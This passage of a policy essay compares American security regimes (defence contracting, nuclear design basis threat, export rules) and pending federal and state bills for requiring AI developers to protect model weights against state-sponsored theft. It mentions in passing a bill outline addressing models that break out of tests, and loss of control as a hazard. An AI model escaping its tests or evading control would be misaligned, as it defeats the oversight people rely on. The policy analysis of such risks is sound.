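The department asked contractors for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Arrington (2026) disagreed in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, writing that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. Arrington was the department's chief information officer and had earlier led the creation of CMMC. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October, the task force reviewing the programme had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix it.

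### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, tells operators more directly which attackers they must stop. Its "design basis threat" describes the attackers that the NRC says a plant must defend against "with high assurance". Federal regulations have included such a description since 1979, in 10 CFR 73.1.

The public text describes well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and are willing to die. They may come in several groups, have help from an insider and use vehicle bombs. The threat also includes cyberattacks. The NRC gives operators more precise details that it keeps from the public, such as the number of attackers. A mock attack force tests each plant's guards at least once every three years.

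Unlike the contracting rules, the nuclear rule depends on results. Buying the right fences isn't enough to comply, because an operator's guards must also defeat mock attackers. RAND's security levels are also based on what an attacker can do, but no government requires AI developers to undergo a mock attack at a chosen level.

A separate rule from 1967, 10 CFR 50.13, limits the operator's duty. An applicant for a reactor licence doesn't have to provide measures "for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* reproduces the full text. The NRC has repeated the exemption in newer licensing rules, including Part 53 for advanced reactors.

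The exemption arose from a dispute over the Turkey Point plant in Florida. An opponent of the plant argued that its reactors should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, answered that the armed forces and security agencies were responsible for defending the country against enemies, and that designing a civilian plant to survive the full range of modern weapons was impractical. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

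The two rules overlap when a foreign government sends a commando team no larger or better armed than the one in the design basis threat. The plant's guards must be able to stop a team of that strength whoever sent it, so the exemption makes little practical difference in that case. The exemption matters for attacks that only a state is likely to mount, such as a missile strike. By contrast, Anthropic's old ASL-3 list excluded even a simple phishing email if a state had aimed it at the company.

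The words "or other person" are harder to interpret because, read literally, they could cover a terrorist group at war with the United States, which is the kind of attacker the design basis threat describes. The rules are consistent only if the operator must stop attackers up to the strength described and the exemption covers anything stronger.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress ordered the NRC to revise its definition of the threat that nuclear plants must defend against. The NRC's 2007 version left out attacks by aircraft, reasoning that a private security force couldn't reasonably be expected to stop them and that other federal agencies were responsible for that. The campaign groups Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace challenged the rule in court in their *Petition for Review* (2007) and lost in 2009.

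A regulator that bases its requirements on what a private force can reasonably defeat may end up including only the attackers that operators can afford to stop. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office warned that the NRC's process had created an appearance of industry influence over how the threat was defined. AI regulators could face the same pressure, especially because few people outside AI companies know what the companies' defences cost.

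### What makes security rules work

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American systems of security rules, which cover defence contracting, classified work, nuclear power, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. They also drew lessons from FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for government use. They identified four elements that such systems need, and found weaknesses in each.

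| Element | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|
| An overseer with enough authority and staff | The number of investigators for health records fell by 30 percent from 2010 to 2023, while breaches and complaints rose |
| Clear security requirements | The government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade |
| Independent checks | Some scanners used to certify payment systems missed known flaws |
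| Consequences for breaking the rules | Until 2005, the grid's industry body couldn't force companies to follow its standards |

The case for independent checks is especially strong. When the government began auditing health companies that had previously assessed themselves, it found widespread violations, and it later found the same among defence contractors. Penalties play a smaller part than one might expect, because regulators usually give a company time to fix a problem and save punishment for serious or repeated neglect.

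Security rules can also lose political support. Congress let the rules for chemical facilities lapse in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them, although the chemicals are as dangerous as before.

Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which system leads to the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. Their findings are stronger on how to get companies to follow rules than on whether the rules stop spies.

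### How well the comparison fits AI developers

Model weights are in some ways easier to protect than weapon designs, because the files are large and weapon designs pass through long chains of suppliers. There are also far fewer companies to inspect, since perhaps a dozen or two develop the most capable AI models, while health-record rules cover more than a million organisations. A small team of skilled government inspectors could visit all of these AI developers, as the NRC does with nuclear plants, without the shortage of assessors that affected CMMC.

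AI developers are harder to protect than defence contractors because they need online access. A contractor can keep classified files on a network with no connection to the internet, but an AI developer earns its money by running its models on machines that answer requests from the public. Rules modelled on classified work would therefore mainly suit the developer's internal models.

Defence contractors accept costly rules because the government is their customer. It can refuse to buy from a company that doesn't comply, and a contractor can often recover some of its security costs through the price it charges. AI developers sell mostly to businesses and the public, so they can more easily turn down government work. Mitch and colleagues note that companies can already avoid the rules on classified work by not seeking classified contracts. A nuclear operator doesn't have this choice, because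 it needs a licence to run a reactor.

Older rules also change too slowly for AI. The department took about six years to put CMMC into contracts after announcing it, and the design basis threat has kept its basic form for decades. AI companies release several generations of models in six years, and attackers can use the new models too. A rule that requires a company to stop a described attacker might last longer than a list of controls, because the company would have to improve its defences as that attacker's tools improved.

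The exemption that spares nuclear plant operators from defending against enemy states is the weakest precedent for leaving state attackers out of AI developers' policies. A missile strike on a reactor would be an open act of war, which the armed forces can deter or answer. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model's weights may never be noticed, so the threat of retaliation deters it much less. The exemption also assumes that the government defends the plant against attacks the operator can't stop, but no agency does this for an AI developer's servers.

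### What Congress asked of AI suppliers

CMMC protects the government's information, so it leaves out most model weights, which belong to the developer. Congress began to close that gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the department to write a security framework for the AI systems it acquires and to make suppliers follow it through their contracts. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers theft, tampering, insiders and the supply chain, and expressly includes model weights and the methods and data used to build a system.

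The section comes close to requiring defence against states without mentioning them. The department must prioritise the most capable systems, those "of highest interest to cyber threat actors". The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for work such as intelligence and military command. Foreign intelligence services are the obvious threat to those networks, so a supplier in that tier would presumably have to plan for them.

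The duty would still depend on what the department buys. If a developer sells it one model and keeps a stronger one for its own research, the section covers the first but probably not the second, even though a foreign service would rather steal the stronger model. The developer could also avoid the duty by giving up the contract. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) mentions that the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026.

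Congress also told the department to weigh better security against slower AI development. Basumallik and colleagues suspect that the department will favour speed, because Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote almost exactly that in a January strategy memo, where he accepted some risk in order to move fast. A fair assessment would also have to count how much faster a rival could move by stealing a model.

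The section has had little visible effect so far. It sets no deadline for the framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC For AI* (2026), and required only a progress report to Congress by June 16, 2026. After that date, *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide from the compliance consultancy Elevate, still described the framework as under development.

Congress wanted the department to build the AI framework onto its existing programmes, including CMMC, as far as possible. But with CMMC suspended, the department no longer requires outside assessments under it, and Section 1513 doesn't require any either. Unless the department adds them, AI suppliers may assess their own compliance with the strictest tier.

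Two other sections of the act mainly concern the department's own use of AI. Section 1512 called for a security policy on the AI the department uses and a report to Congress by August 31, 2026. Section 1533 requires a common way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of the department's major systems by January 2028. Neither section sets a level of attacker that a developer must be able to stop.

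## Proposals to require state-level security by law

A developer can avoid the Pentagon's security rules for AI suppliers by turning down the contract. Legislators could require every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model to withstand attacks by states, whether or not it has a Pentagon contract. No defence stops every spy, so the law would have to name a class of attack, such as RAND's OC4, and require security that would defeat most operations of that class. A developer would break the law if a realistic test showed that an OC4 team could probably reach its weights, even if nobody had stolen them.

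California's duty is much lighter, because a developer with weak defences complies if it describes them accurately and does what it described. A duty of reasonable care is also lighter, because a developer that lost its weights to a foreign intelligence service could show that it met the duty by proving that better defences would have cost more than they were worth. That argument would fail under a duty to withstand the attack, though the developer could avoid the cost by not building the model.

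### SB 1047 and advanced persistent threats

California's legislature came fairly close to requiring state-level security in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. Before training a model, developers had to put in place "reasonable" protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These had to be appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

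Most advanced persistent threats are states, so a developer could hardly have excluded states from its plans, as Anthropic excluded targeted state operations the following October. But the bill required reasonable protections, which can fail. If Chinese intelligence had accessed the weights through a flaw in a supplier's software, the developer could have argued that no reasonable company would have caught the flaw.

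An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued. If a violation led to injury, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained on $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53, California's current law, caps fines at $1 million per violation.

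Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost. He thought it could burden harmless uses of large models and miss small, dangerous ones. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but it has little bearing on whether developers of the largest models should prepare for state attackers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and found that state legislators had turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. All three made large developers publish plans that explain their security measures. Illinois has since gone somewhat further by requiring developers to adopt safeguards, not just describe them. From January 2027, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires large developers to safeguard their weights against theft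 and tampering, according to Nee in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. That requirement doesn't by itself settle how capable an attacker the safeguards must stop.

### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration tried export controls instead. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion mostly covered advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To keep such weights in a foreign data centre, a company needed a licence or an exemption and had to meet security conditions.

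The department clearly had states in mind, since it wanted to keep chips and weights away from China and other rivals. But its conditions mostly prescribed security controls, so a company that put them in place would have complied even if a foreign intelligence service had got past them. Companies that ignored the conditions risked losing their permission to export, as well as the usual penalties for breaking export law.

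The rule also gave developers no new duty to secure models they kept in the United States, although a spy would want those copies just as much as copies stored abroad.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The administration called the rule burdensome and bad for relations with other countries. As a result, nobody learned whether the export conditions would have made weights harder to steal.

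### The first FRONTIER Act

By the end of 2026, Congress was considering several frontier AI bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That draft called for studies of weight security, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It would also have let companies share information about cyber threats until 2035 without worrying about antitrust law, one of the industry's requests.

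Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill in July with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, taken in over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. It would require them to publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, their "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

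That clause names no attacker. It even drops California's phrase about "internal or external parties".

Other parts of the July bill could still have led to a stricter rule. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have had 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and could perhaps have made developers name the attackers they planned for. An independent auditor would have checked each year whether a developer followed its framework.

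Organisations licensed by the government would also have assessed the safeguards of the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have judged whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, including harm arising from how the developer stored the model and from help with a "cyber weapon" that wasn't publicly available. An assessor could therefore have considered the risk of a foreign intelligence service stealing a model and using it to prepare an attack on a power grid, a case that California's definition mostly leaves out. But the developer could still have argued that the model's benefits outweighed that risk.

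The July bill also treated any theft of weights as a critical safety incident, including covert theft by a state, which the reporting rules in California and New York do not always cover.

The bill would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment in some circumstances, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favoured the bill. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. If its security clause had stayed vague, states might have found it harder to require better security.

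### Three bills in December

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Two rival bills appeared within weeks. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

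| Bill | Who examines the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Set safety standards and block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Withhold the approval a developer needs to release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, without setting binding safety standards |

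None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Public debate about them has mostly been about what models do after release. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills on testing, approval and liability, but don't discuss stolen weights. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions civil penalties, emergency powers and models that break out of tests, but not theft or foreign spies.

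Requiring approval before release is a poor substitute for requiring security, because a model can be stolen before it is approved. If a developer finishes training a model in March and the government approves it in June, a spy could copy the weights in April and use them without approval. The SAFE AI Act would do better than a simple release licence, since evaluators would test models before the company used them internally, but the weights are worth stealing even during training. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring protections before training started.

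Regulators could probably use some of these powers to create a security rule, either in the standards under the SAFE AI Act or in the conditions for approval under MONITOR. The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. The Center could in principle slow a developer down until the developer's security caught up, much as Amodei proposed in November. It might not do so, because it would have eighteen urgent things to regulate and may not start with espionage.

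The bill's liability rule looks less useful here. It would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a foreign officer directed a stolen model to attack a hospital, the model's user would have intended the attack, so the developer would have a plausible defence.

Another 2026 proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have the government sort models into hazard levels and set safeguards for each, as it already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The hazards are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Defence and intelligence agencies would help define the levels within six months. Because these agencies know how states steal secrets, they would be well placed to add the level of attacker that the safeguards at each hazard level must stop.

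### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues at RAND set out the choices more systematically, rating four ways to improve developers' security based on interviews and their study of other industries. Their ratings are judgements about designs that nobody has tried on AI companies.

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that sets and enforces rules for all high-risk developers | High | High | Heavy |
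| Authorisation for federal use | A developer must meet security standards before agencies can use its models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium writes the standards and lists certified companies | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary collaboration | Government and companies share intelligence, expertise and standards work | Low | Low | Light |

Only the government-enforced option explicitly aims to protect against states. A developer would register its model and assess its own risks, and the regulator would assign it to a tier. The developer would then submit a security plan for approval and face inspections, audits and attacks by government testers. If the developer fell short, the regulator could order repairs, impose rising penalties, publicize the failure or suspend the developer's operations. Mitch and colleagues called this design SAFE-AI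 in 2025, before the bill with almost the same name.

Authorisation for federal use has the same weakness as Section 1513, which is that developers can avoid the requirements by giving up federal business. More may do so if the standards are demanding. Industry certification would benefit from engineers who know what works, but a consortium that asked for expensive defences against spies might soon lose members. Those that stayed would probably be the companies that already had good security.

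Voluntary collaboration may be weaker than a legal requirement, but it includes access to government penetration testing and staff vetting, which a company can't easily reproduce. A law that required developers to defend against states would need to come with the same help.

Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends on how dangerous lawmakers think frontier AI is. Strict rules make sense if it could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones may be enough if it couldn't. This is correct but incomplete, because a lawmaker also has to believe that better security would reduce the danger.

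### The case for a binding duty

The best reason for a legal duty is that it would bind competitors together, which answers the collective-action argument at least among American developers.

Lawmakers also have existing requirements to build on. Nearly all the state and international frameworks compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, require security measures such as protecting model weights. Specifying which level of attacker developers must defend against would make that duty more precise.

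A fixed legal duty would also help companies' security staff. An engineer who wants $200 million for an isolated data centre now has to persuade executives that a state attack is likely. Under the duty, the engineer would only have to show that the company couldn't pass inspection without the data centre.

### Timing and feasibility

The first difficulty is that the law may take effect too late. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, most of which would take effect 18 months after passage, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. Anthropic forecasts that its models could be doing the work of top research teams well before then.

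A delay does less harm for SL5, the highest level, because developers may not be able to reach it before then anyway. A delay is harder to justify for SL4 or ordinary controls. Meserole, who heads the industry's Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that new AI abilities don't require new security practices, and listed important practices such as layered defences, access controls and penetration testing. Developers can start on these now, but they fall far short of the chips and buildings that SL5 requires. The testimony therefore supports an early deadline for basic controls more than it supports the idea that basic controls are enough.

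A law could also require a level of security that is impossible to achieve. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right that developers can't withstand OC5 attacks, a legal duty to do so would effectively ban building the model, and lawmakers who want a ban should say so. A duty to withstand only OC4 attacks avoids most of this problem.

A developer can also copy a model without access to its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Meserole warned that foreign rivals do this on an industrial scale and get the abilities without the safeguards. A state that can distil a model through its public service may not bother to break into a data centre. Distillation therefore reduces the value of a security duty for models on sale, but not for internal models, which are often stronger and whose answers outsiders never see.

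### Small developers and open models

Strict security costs roughly the same whether a developer has ten billion dollars or half a billion. RAND assumes a heavy burden in its rating of the government-enforced option. Congress could spare smaller companies by using thresholds like those in the July FRONTIER Act, which required the full outside assessment only for companies spending more than $10 billion on AI.

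A spending threshold would exempt small developers. If one of them built a model as capable as those of its largest rivals, a foreign intelligence service would have reason to steal the small developer's model instead. A duty based on what the model can do would close that gap, but the small developer would then have to meet the security requirement. It could rent space in a secure data centre run by another company, which would be cheaper than building one. The operator would probably be one of the three or four largest technology companies, which would then have physical control over their competitors' best models.

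If a law applied only to secret weights, developers could easily avoid its security requirements by publishing their weights. A law could prevent this by banning the publication of models above some level of danger, but the ban would harm researchers and companies that rely on open models. It might also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

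The 2025 export rule exempted open weights. That was tolerable while the best open models were not very dangerous, but a similar exemption would make little sense in a law meant to keep dangerous models away from hostile states.

### What the government would gain

A government that enforces state-level security learns where the weights are, who has access to them and which defences are weak, and it may also acquire copies. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had assessed more than 40 models under voluntary agreements, and developers sometimes gave it versions with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Those reviews examine what a model can do, not how well the company guards it. But if evaluators keep copies on their own machines, a foreign intelligence service could steal the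 model from there too. Any security duty on developers should also apply to the government's copies, and evaluators who work inside a company should count as insiders.

If the government must approve a developer's security, an administration with a grudge against the company could find fault for reasons unrelated to the risk of theft. Security findings are unusually easy to abuse because officials can keep the evidence secret. The centre has no permanent legal basis, and SecureWorld reports that White House officials forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. It also reports that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

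Published standards, a right of appeal to a judge with a security clearance, and inspectors whom the White House can't easily dismiss would reduce the danger but not remove it. Someone who fears their own government more than foreign ones could reasonably prefer weaker security rules, particularly for a model that could help a government watch or control its citizens.

### A phased rule, worked through

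Much of the objection about timing and cost is to imposing one strict standard on everyone at once. A phased rule would require stronger security as models became more dangerous. The following version is hypothetical.

| Level | What the model can do | Attack its developer must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help a science graduate make a known biological weapon | OC3 |
| 2 | Break into well-protected systems through unknown flaws, without human help | OC4 |
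| 3 | Do the work of a leading AI research team | OC5 |

The government would test the models, because developers testing their own would have a financial incentive to find them harmless. A developer couldn't train a model it expected to reach a given level until inspectors had approved the developer's security for that level.

The rule would fail if the duty began only when a model reached the level, because OC4 defences take a long time to build. It needs an earlier warning line. For example, a regulator might measure hacking ability by the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes half the time, with Level 2 starting at 64 hours. If that length doubles every four months and the defences take 16 months to build, developers must start building four doublings earlier, when their models reach 4 hours (64 ÷ 2⁴). A warning line at 16 hours would give them only eight months.

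Progress might also speed up. If the doubling time fell to two months just after a developer crossed the 4-hour line, its models would be ready for Level 2 in eight months, when its defences were only half built. The developer would then have to wait another eight months, and it would certainly ask Congress for an exemption. The regulator could allow it to train the model at a smaller site that was already secure, with no customers and few staff. Anything looser would make the rule ineffective in the situation it was written for.

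Inspection would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. An OC4 team, as RAND defines it, has 100 people, a year and $10 million. Testing six developers at full scale would take $60 million and 600 skilled attackers, more people than a government could easily spare. Inspectors could save most of that by giving a smaller team some access at the start. For example, they might give five people an engineer's password and laptop and see whether they could get the weights out. A developer that failed this test would have no reason to pay for the full one.

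The phased rule deals fairly well with cost, since a start-up whose models stay below Level 1 has no obligations under it, and partly with timing, if the forecasts are accurate. It does nothing to limit the government's power, and it makes the problem of open models more pressing. Once anyone publishes a Level 2 model, American developers would be paying to stop spies from stealing abilities they could download. The regulator should then raise the threshold to cover only models clearly better than the published one. Developers would already have built the more expensive defences, but could use them to protect the next model.
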